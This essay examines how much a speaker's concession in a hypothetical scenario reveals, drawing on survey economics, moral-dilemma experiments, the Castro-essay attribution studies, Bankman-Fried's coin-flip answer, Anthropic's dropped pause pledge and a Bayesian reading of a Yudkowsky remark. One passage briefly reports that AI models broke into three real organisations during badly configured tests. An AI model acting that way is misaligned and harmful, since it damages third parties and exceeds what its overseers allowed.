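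Richard Carson and Theodore Groves made that last complaint, and they think economists have been asking the wrong question. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2007), they worked out how a rational person would answer a survey, given what she stood to gain from each answer. Their later commentary, *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions* (Carson and Groves, 2010), calls a question consequential if the respondent believes her answer might influence a decision she cares about, even if the chance is small. Otherwise the question is inconsequential, and every answer serves her interests equally well, so economic theory predicts nothing about what she will say.

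On this view, it was a mistake to call all survey questions hypothetical. Most experiments on hypothetical bias compare real payments with answers to inconsequential questions, and Carson and Groves call such tests "completely useless" for judging surveys that might affect policy. They prefer a case from Rhode Island, where officials surveyed residents about a water supply before holding a binding referendum. In the survey, 48% of people supported paying $250, and 46% voted for it in the referendum. The results of a field experiment reported in *Truth in Consequentiality* also suggest that people can answer truthfully about public goods if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

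A consequential question can also give people a reason to lie. Suppose a charity asks whether you would donate to restore a wetland. If you say yes, the charity is more likely to start the project, and you can then leave other people to pay for it. Carson and Groves therefore expect the survey to overstate how much people value the wetland and the donations to understate it, so the difference between the two does not measure the error in either.

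When someone makes a concession in a hypothetical scenario, a listener can ask what they thought their answer might affect. What Yudkowsky told Faggella could affect Yudkowsky's reputation but not whether anyone created kind superintelligences, so he had little practical reason to think hard about it. He wanted governments to act on his essay in TIME, which gave him a reason to think carefully, but also a reason to write whatever would persuade them.

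Economists have become less dismissive of hypothetical questions. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) says they long rejected such questions because of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose. It cites newer work in which carefully designed questions predicted real choices. Bias remains a concern, and the paper recommends using hypothetical answers together with evidence from real choices.

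### The mice

Psychologists cannot endanger people to study moral choices, so in 2018 Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets of Ghent University used mice. Participants first answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Later, each participant came to a laboratory and saw two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A machine was about to give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal electric shock, and the participant had 20 seconds to press a button that would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but participants did not know that. A separate group only read about the situation and said what they would do.

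Of the people who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who read the description said they would. People were about twice as likely to refuse when the choice was hypothetical (34%) as in the laboratory (16%).

Economists mostly find that people overstate their generosity, but in this experiment with mice, people overstated their reluctance to do harm. A listener who discounts hypothetical answers because of the economists' findings might conclude that someone who accepts a sacrifice in a hypothetical scenario would refuse to make it in real life. For the people in this experiment, that conclusion would be wrong more often than right.

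The difference between the groups does not show how many individuals would have changed their minds. If the groups were alike, at least 18% of people would have acted differently from what they said, since 34% refused in one case and 16% in the other. The figure could be as high as 50% if everyone who refused in the laboratory would have agreed on paper. Interpreting one person's answer requires knowing which figure is closer to the truth, and the experiment could not determine that because nobody answered both versions.

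In the study by Bostyn and his colleagues, participants' answers to the earlier dilemmas about people did not predict who pressed the button, though they did predict some of what participants felt and thought about the decision. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

That conclusion is stronger than one experiment can support. Besides being imaginary, the earlier questions involved killing people, while the real choice involved shocking a mouse. A person may readily shock one mouse to spare five others but refuse to kill a human being for any number. It is also hard to predict who will press a button when 84% of people press it. And each person made only one real choice, but a habit of weighing outcomes might show only over many, just as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows.

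In one of several commentaries published in 2019, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene argued that the Ghent team had overlooked relevant evidence and misunderstood what trolley dilemmas are best for. Greene uses the dilemmas to study how people make moral judgements, which doesn't require them to predict what anyone will do. The Ghent researchers had already granted part of this in their original paper, which called research on hypothetical dilemmas valuable for understanding moral thinking, so the two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Neither side gives a critic much support for treating someone's answer to a trolley dilemma as a prediction of what that person would do.

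In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues gave participants a real choice between keeping money while another person received electric shocks and giving it up to prevent them. Other people said what they would do in a hypothetical version. Their answers differed from the real choices, sometimes dramatically, and mostly overstated how willing people were to give up money to prevent the shocks. As the researchers added more detail about the situation to the hypothetical version, the answers moved closer to real behaviour.

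Their result fits both the economists' findings and the results with mice, if people in each case misjudge what the moment will feel like. Someone reading a questionnaire does not feel the money in her hand or watch the seconds run out. In 2014 and 2016, two teams staged trolley dilemmas in virtual reality and also found people more willing to sacrifice one person there than on paper, though nobody was at risk. The scenario Yudkowsky answered had almost no detail, so he did not have to picture who would do the killing or how.

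Some people do face such choices at work. The article *One R or the other* gives the example of people who decide about experiments on animals. They are supposed to replace animals where possible, reduce the number used and refine the methods to lessen suffering. These principles can conflict, for example when using fewer animals would make each one suffer more. The article proposes studying these people's judgements in their own setting, because trolley problems may reveal little about it. Like the obstetricians who remembered how to treat severe bleeding, they may describe their own conduct more accurately than students who have never worked with laboratory animals.

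### Whether ethicists act on their views

If reflection brought people's conduct into line with their stated views, ethicists' conduct should match their views more closely than other people's does. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a 2014 study. They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, replying to students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They asked respondents what they thought was right and what they did, and for some questions they could also check the conduct directly.

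The ethicists held stricter views on some matters but did not behave clearly better on any. Meat is the best example. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

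However, ethicists do sometimes act on the views they state. On voting, their conduct matched their views more closely than the other two groups' did, but on charity it matched less closely. A vote takes an hour and a serious donation costs money every year, so perhaps ethicists, like many people, follow their principles when doing so is easy.

In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel checked which philosophy books were missing from academic libraries. Among fairly obscure books, which mainly professors and advanced students would borrow, those on ethics were about 50% more likely to be missing. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows who took them.

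These findings support Brennan's claim that ethicists mostly ignore their conclusions outside the classroom. But they concern demands that ethicists make on themselves, such as giving up meat, which most people would like to escape. A conclusion that permits something tempting might affect conduct more than one that forbids it. It is easier to imagine someone acting on the belief that they may break a rule than on the belief that they must give away a third of their salary.

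### Bankman-Fried's double or nothing

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, on his podcast. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite, a follower of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average result of a gamble, however widely the results vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

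Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of getting a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried answered on the assumption that the two Earths would be in universes that did not interact, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and the prize would not double anything. He also asked how you could know that the offer was genuine, but setting that aside, he was willing to take "the pure hypothetical". Cowen asked whether repeating the bet would lead him into nonexistence through the St Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a game that has an infinite average payout but nearly always pays little. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

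Each round multiplies the average value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds the average is 1.02¹⁰, about 1.22 times the starting value. The chance that anything survives is 0.51¹⁰, about 0.12%, and if it does, there are 1,024 Earths. He would have to play about 35 rounds to double the average, and the chance of survival would then be about one in 17 billion. Repeating the gamble lowers the chance of survival much faster here than in Aaronson's case, where each gamble had a 98% chance of success.

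The calculation is correct, and a person who is risk-neutral about the number of Earths should keep playing. So Bankman-Fried's answer is good evidence that he held the theory Cowen was asking about, or at least that he would defend it in public. His first condition, that the second Earth be a true addition, supports this, because someone who merely liked gambling would have no reason to care about it.

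FTX collapsed that November. It had passed billions of dollars in customer deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and had dated him, testified that he talked about being happy to flip a coin if tails destroyed the world and heads made it more than twice as good. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan brought up the coin flip and treated it as an important explanation for Bankman-Fried's conduct.

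Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with the prosecution in the hope of a lighter sentence, so her account calls for caution. But she probably didn't invent it, because it matches what Bankman-Fried told Cowen before anyone was on trial.

The coin flip is less useful for explaining the crime, because it concerns risk and the jury convicted Bankman-Fried of deceiving people about their money. A risk-neutral person can bet his own fortune openly. Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had a place in his utilitarianism. If she was right, that remark would have been a much better warning to his customers than anything he told Cowen, because in it he rejected the side constraints that most people would expect to keep someone who takes large bets from committing fraud.

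Soon after the collapse, a Vox reporter asked him in an exchange of messages whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, and he agreed that a lot of it was. He later said he had meant only the ethics that companies display for publicity. If he was referring to all his talk of ethics, his answer to Cowen might also have been part of the front, and something else, such as greed or panic, would have to explain his conduct.

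Hindsight makes the case look stronger than it is. People quote the interview because FTX failed. Had the company prospered, few would remember the answer. Many philosophy students have accepted bets like Cowen's in class, and nobody tracks how many later stole. Nor do people search the interviews of fraudsters who never discussed utilitarianism for remarks that should have given them away. The case drew attention because the answer and the disaster occurred together, so it cannot show how often they do.

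The answer was at least on record before the collapse, so critics did not have to reinterpret something vague afterward. It also resembled his approach to money. In 2020 he had argued on Twitter that he would stake more on a good bet than the Kelly criterion recommends. That hypothetical concerned his own trade, in which he had experience and the power to act, so an investor could reasonably have taken it more seriously than the one about Earths. To learn more, someone would have to collect such answers from many founders and then wait to see whether their companies succeeded or failed.

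### A promise to pause

Institutions also say what they would do under imagined conditions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the AI company Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could apply the safeguards the policy required. Anthropic added that it could imagine loosening these restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

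Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors. The exception, which used to cover an emergency, now covers a close race, which is normal in the industry.

Anthropic did stop some of its work that summer. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused for several weeks the riskier simulated tasks it uses to train models by trial and error. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

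A pledge of this sort is worded like a concession ("if this happened, we would do that"), but it also invites other people to rely on it. The doctor who says she would treat the younger patient is only describing herself. If she later changes her mind, she was mistaken or has changed, but she has not let anyone down. When a company promises to pause, employees may join because of the pledge, and legislators may feel less need for a law. They have grounds for complaint if the company withdraws the pledge, even if the condition was never met and the company therefore never broke its word.

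People make promises partly because they expect to feel differently later. When Anthropic made the pledge, anyone could foresee that a pause would hurt the company most if rivals were close behind. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for withdrawing the pledge, though it may still be a good reason. Someone who believes that a pause by one company would only let less careful ones take the lead can think Anthropic was right to withdraw the pledge but wrong to have made it in that form.

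A concession is also better evidence of a company's values if the company had not promised to make it. Breaking a promise damages a company's reputation, so when a company keeps one, an observer cannot tell whether it cares about safety or about being seen to keep its word. The pauses of summer 2026 came after Anthropic had dropped the pledge, so they are better evidence of what its managers thought worthwhile at the time. But they were much smaller than what the company had once promised. The economists found that what people say they would pay best matches what they do pay when the sums are small, and a company that will suspend some of its training for several weeks may still be unwilling to stop building its main product while its competitors carry on.

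## How much one concession should change a listener's mind

Listeners usually have to judge a concession long before they can check it against what the speaker does. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a similar task, in which people guess a writer's beliefs from an essay whose conclusion someone else chose.

### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's answer in a political science exam. Each essay either defended or attacked Castro. The students also saw the exam question, so they knew whether the writer had been assigned a side or was free to choose one. They then predicted how the writer would respond to ten statements about Cuba, scored in total from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The students' own views averaged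 about 32 on this scale.

| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Instructor chose the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

The students made only a little allowance for the fact that the instructor had assigned the side. If an essay on an assigned side reveals nothing about its writer, the two scores in the bottom row should be the same. They were 21 points apart, half the gap for writers who chose freely.

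Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had been inattentive or had doubted the story about the exam. So in a second experiment, with 97 students, they presented the essays as opening speeches for a college debate, where people often argue for things they don't believe. The gap again shrank by only about half when the team's adviser chose the side, even though students who read an assigned speech for Castro rated the debater's freedom at about 2 out of 7. Requiring some students to first write a speech for an assigned side themselves made no consistent difference to their ratings.

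The third experiment used taped speeches about racial segregation, and the speakers had a list of ready-made arguments. The 121 students included in the analysis still thought speakers tended to believe what they had been told to argue. They also drew conclusions about the speakers' views on trade unions and states' rights, which the speeches had not discussed.

Psychologists now call this tendency the correspondence bias. Gilbert and Malone's *The Correspondence Bias* (1995) defines it as inferring a person's lasting traits from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain, and reports dozens of replications.

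### Whether the students were mistaken

Jones and Harris had doubts about this themselves. The writers could have refused the assignment, and those who accepted it chose their own arguments. A student who easily thinks of arguments for Castro may well have some sympathy for him. Jones and Harris expected the effect to disappear if someone merely read out a prepared speech under strong pressure.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, develop this into an objection to the whole literature. They argue that the students made an error only if practically everyone would write whatever an instructor asked. If some of Castro's fiercest opponents would refuse to defend him, the people who defend him will on average be friendlier to him than people in general. They cite Morris and Larrick (1995), who repeated the Castro experiment and also asked participants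 how likely people were to comply. On average, participants thought 85% would, and their judgements of the writers were consistent with that estimate.

But people can reason consistently from false assumptions. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, points to studies in which people guessed the views of other participants from essays those participants had actually written under instruction. The guesses were closer to the positions in the essays than to what the writers said they believed. One source of the error may be that people misjudge how often others comply. In a 1980 study by Sherman, nearly three quarters of students predicted that they would refuse to write an essay against their own views, according to Gilbert and Malone. About 67% of students complied when asked to write one, according to Walker and colleagues. Someone who expects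 most people to refuse will read too much into an essay by someone who agreed to write it.

The bias also depends on how much freedom people think the writer had. Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, cites studies in which people who recognised that the writer had no choice did not show the bias. Forsyth also cites a comparison in which Americans showed a stronger bias than Japanese participants but also thought the writer was less constrained.

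### An imposed question and a chosen answer

In a hypothetical question, the speaker chooses only from the options the questioner provides. The speaker is therefore constrained like the student whose instructor chose the side, but still has some choice, like the student who chose freely. A listener should treat the choice between the options as evidence about the speaker, but not the fact that all the options are terrible. For example, a doctor asked which of two patients she would let die cannot choose to save both.

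If the Castro results carry over to hypothetical questions, listeners will also tend to blame the speaker for the options she was given. This is an extrapolation, because Jones and Harris did not study such questions. A researcher could test it by playing the same answer to two groups, telling one that the interviewer had invented the scenario and the other that the speaker had.

The questioner may also look better than he should. Gilbert and Malone describe an experiment in which Lee Ross and two colleagues randomly assigned people to be quizmasters or contestants. The quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge, the contestants got most of them wrong, and observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter. Similarly, a host who invents an awful scenario about sacrificing humanity may look better than the guest who has to say something awful in reply.

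Listeners can also miss the condition altogether. One reader of *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* thought that many people hear "X would imply Y" as "X and Y" because they can't hold so much in mind without slowing down or drawing a diagram. The reader thought a short lecture on deterrence would have improved Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, but that always simplifying in this way would make it impossible to discuss hard problems in AI alignment.

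The participant who suspected such listeners of refusing to consider X answered that people can follow an implication when it makes sense to them and they care about it. A third thought Yudkowsky could have avoided the misreadings of his essay, since five minutes' thought would have shown him that the sentences about nuclear war were likely to be misread.

Limited attention may explain some misreadings, since Walker and colleagues mention studies in which people drew stronger conclusions about someone's character when their minds were busy. But it can't explain all of them. A commenter in the same thread wrote that Yudkowsky "views airstrikes leading to global nuclear warfare as okay if AI is slowed down". Yudkowsky had asked governments to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange because he expected AI to kill everyone, and the commenter could take as long as he liked to reread the essay.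 Shorter sentences may help a listener who loses track of the condition, but not one who refuses to consider it.

### The calculation

A listener who keeps the condition in mind still has to decide how far to change her opinion of the speaker. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how. Let H be a claim about the speaker, such as that he is callous, and let C be the fact that he made the concession. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Then

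P(H | C) / P(not H | C) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(C | H) / P(C | not H)].

After the listener hears the concession, the odds of the claim equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the concession is if the claim is true than if it is false. If callous and kind people are equally likely to make the concession, the ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing from it about whether the speaker is callous, however shocking it sounds.

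Forsyth used the rule to study 221 students who read essays about seat belts. Before reading an assigned essay against seat belts, students thought that about 26% of their fellow students opposed seat belts. After reading it, they thought there was a 54% chance that the writer opposed them. The odds rose from 0.35 to 1.17, so on average students treated the essay as about 3.3 times as likely to come from an opponent as from anyone else. An assigned essay in favour of seat belts raised the estimate of support only from 60% to 66.5%, and that rise could have been due to chance.

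A ratio of 3.3 looks too high. If every opponent would write the essay when told to, 70% of other students would have to refuse to produce that ratio. In Sherman's study only about a third refused, and that rate would give a ratio of about 1.5 and raise 26% to only 34%. Students may also have learned something from the essay's arguments, but those would have to be very revealing to make up the difference. Walker and colleagues' objection seems right in principle, since people should learn something from an assigned essay, but these students probably inferred too much from it.

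The same method works for Yudkowsky's remark that he would trade humanity for kind, happy successors. The numbers in the table below are invented, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| | He is indifferent to humanity's survival | He ranks options by their consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the remark | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of the remark if the claim is true | 0.9 | 0.8 |
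| Chance of the remark if the claim is false | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 16 |
| Probability after the remark | 14% | 87% |

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 16 gives 48 to 7, which is a probability of 48/55, or about 87%.

On these numbers, the remark gives critics only weak evidence that Yudkowsky doesn't care about humanity, because many people who care deeply about it might still accept the trade if the successors were good enough. The remark is strong evidence about how he reasons about ethics, because a person who thinks it is always wrong to sacrifice the innocent would rarely accept the trade.

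The chance that other people would say the same thing also limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 0.5% chance that Yudkowsky wants humanity gone. Even if everyone who wanted that would accept the trade, if 30% of other people would accept it too, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the probability would rise only to about 1.6%.

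The 87% depends heavily on the 0.05. People with strict side constraints may say loosely that they "would" make a trade when they mean only that its result would be better. If 20% of them would talk that way, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability to 63%. The two columns also imply slightly different chances that Yudkowsky would make the remark at all, 33% and 27.5%. Lowering the 0.3 to 0.24 would make these chances equal and raise the 14% to about 16%.

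### What makes a concession informative

A scenario that the speaker brings up himself is usually better evidence of what is on his mind than one the host raises. Suppose 10% of people who are preoccupied with humanity's successors would raise the trade unprompted, compared with 1% of everyone else. Raising it is rare in both groups, but ten times as likely in the first. If a host asked everyone about the trade, perhaps 80% of the first group and 40% of the second would accept it, so accepting would be only twice as likely in the first. Nobody can tell which calculation applies to the successor remark without knowing what Faggella asked.

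The choice of question can be informative too. Jennings notes that an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer only if the writer's views affected neither the side the instructor chose nor the pressure to comply. Similarly, an interviewer may ask about posthuman successors because his guest has talked about them before. The question is then some evidence about the guest, but a listener who already knows about the earlier remarks should not count them twice.

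How the listener came across the concession also matters. Yudkowsky answers many strange questions in public. If a caring person had a 3% chance of sounding callous in each of 100 independent answers, they would have a 95% chance of sounding callous at least once. A critic who searched all the answers for the worst one would probably find something to quote whether or not the speaker was callous. A listener who sees only the quotation should compare it with the worst remark that the same search would find from a caring person.

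Observers learn more about a person from acts that go against the pressure of the situation. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with museum visitors, half of whom would leave a donation if nobody was watching. In their model, a donation made without pressure should raise an observer's estimate of the visitor's generosity by 0.39 standard deviations. The increase should be only 0.08 if the attendant has just begged for money to keep the museum open, and 0.75 if the collection jar is missing and the visitor finds a way to give anyway.

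A reader of Ngo's post made a similar point about persuading the public that AI is dangerous. Investors trust a founder who has mortgaged his parents' house to fund his company, because he has put the house at risk and they can check the mortgage with the lender. A speaker also harms his own standing when he makes a concession that will horrify his audience, so the concession is good evidence that he means what he says. It is weaker evidence that he is callous, since honest people make such concessions too. The harm also depends on the audience. Yudkowsky's host, Faggella, hopes for a worthy successor to humanity, so accepting the trade probably did Yudkowsky little harm with him, though it has done him some harm since Torres quoted it.

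A listener can also compare the answer with what the question required. In the second Castro experiment, some debaters who had been told to take a side gave balanced speeches instead. Readers rated those told to attack Castro as more favorable to him (about 40) than those told to defend him (33), because they took a half-hearted speech as a sign that the debater disagreed with the assignment. Similarly, a speaker who accepts humanity's sacrifice and adds "good riddance" has gone further than the question required, while one who insists on conditions has held back.

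If Yudkowsky supplied the word "reliable" himself, it is evidence against the claim that he is indifferent to humanity's survival. Someone who was indifferent would lose nothing if the attempt failed, and so would accept even an unreliable method. Yudkowsky also describes the successors as conscious beings who care about each other, which is a reason for the trade that someone who merely disliked people would be less likely to give.

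A listener can multiply the likelihood ratios from a speaker's answers to several different questions if each answer adds new information. Answers to ten versions of the same question shouldn't be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence. Yudkowsky's rejection of unfeeling successors barely affects the claim in the first column of the table, because someone indifferent to humanity could also reject them.

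A speaker's stated constraints are evidence mainly about the claim in the second column. Yudkowsky and Soares have written that killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision sounds like the behaviour of a supervillain. A person who ranks options only by their consequences might also write this, since such killing nearly always ends badly. If that person were half as likely to write it as someone who accepts a side constraint, the 87% would fall to 77%. A constraint is stronger evidence if the speaker stated it before anyone criticised him, because after criticism nearly everyone has a reason to sound moderate.

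Conduct helps a listener judge a speaker's values only when the competing claims about those values predict different conduct. Yudkowsky has spent years trying to stop companies from building superintelligence, but this doesn't show whether he cares about humanity or only about good successors. He expects present methods to produce successors with no value at all, so someone who cared only about good successors would campaign just as hard. If researchers learned to build kind, conscious machines, the two motives would predict different conduct, and people could see whether he supported a launch that left no room for humans.

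### Questions for the speaker

Asking Yudkowsky a few more questions would do more to settle what the remark shows than further argument about its wording.

| Question | What the answer would help to separate |
|---|---|
| Who introduced the scenario, and who said "the only way"? | What was on his mind and what was on his host's |
| Would you prefer successors alone, or successors alongside humans? | Caring about humanity, indifference and hostility |
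| Would you accept if the successors were no more numerous or happier than the people they replaced? | Wanting much more happiness and preferring successors to humans |
| Would you go ahead if most people refused? | Ranking options by consequences and respecting consent |
| Would you carry it out, or do you only think the result would be better? | Endorsement and a ranking of outcomes |
| How unreliable could the method be before you refused? | Valuing humanity almost as much as the successors and valuing it far less |

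His answer to the last question could even measure how much he values humanity's survival relative to the successors. Suppose a failed attempt would leave neither humans nor successors, and he judges gambles by their average value. If he would refuse only when the chance of success was below 90%, humanity's survival is worth 90% as much to him as the successors are. If he would accept a 1% chance, it is worth at most a hundredth as much.

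He has partly answered the question about humans and successors living together. In 2025 he and Soares wrote that they hoped for a future in which humans live alongside strange new civilisations. If 95% of people who care about humanity would write this, and 30% of those who are indifferent would, the 14% probability of indifference from the table would drop to about 5%, which is where the listener started. But an indifferent author might write the same thing to reassure his readers. If 60% of indifferent people would do so, the probability would drop only to 9%.

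A listener could also learn only a little from reassuring answers he gave now, because he has had good reason to give them since Torres's articles. If he said instead that he would go ahead even if most people refused, a listener should take it very seriously, because he would be saying it despite the pressure to reassure.
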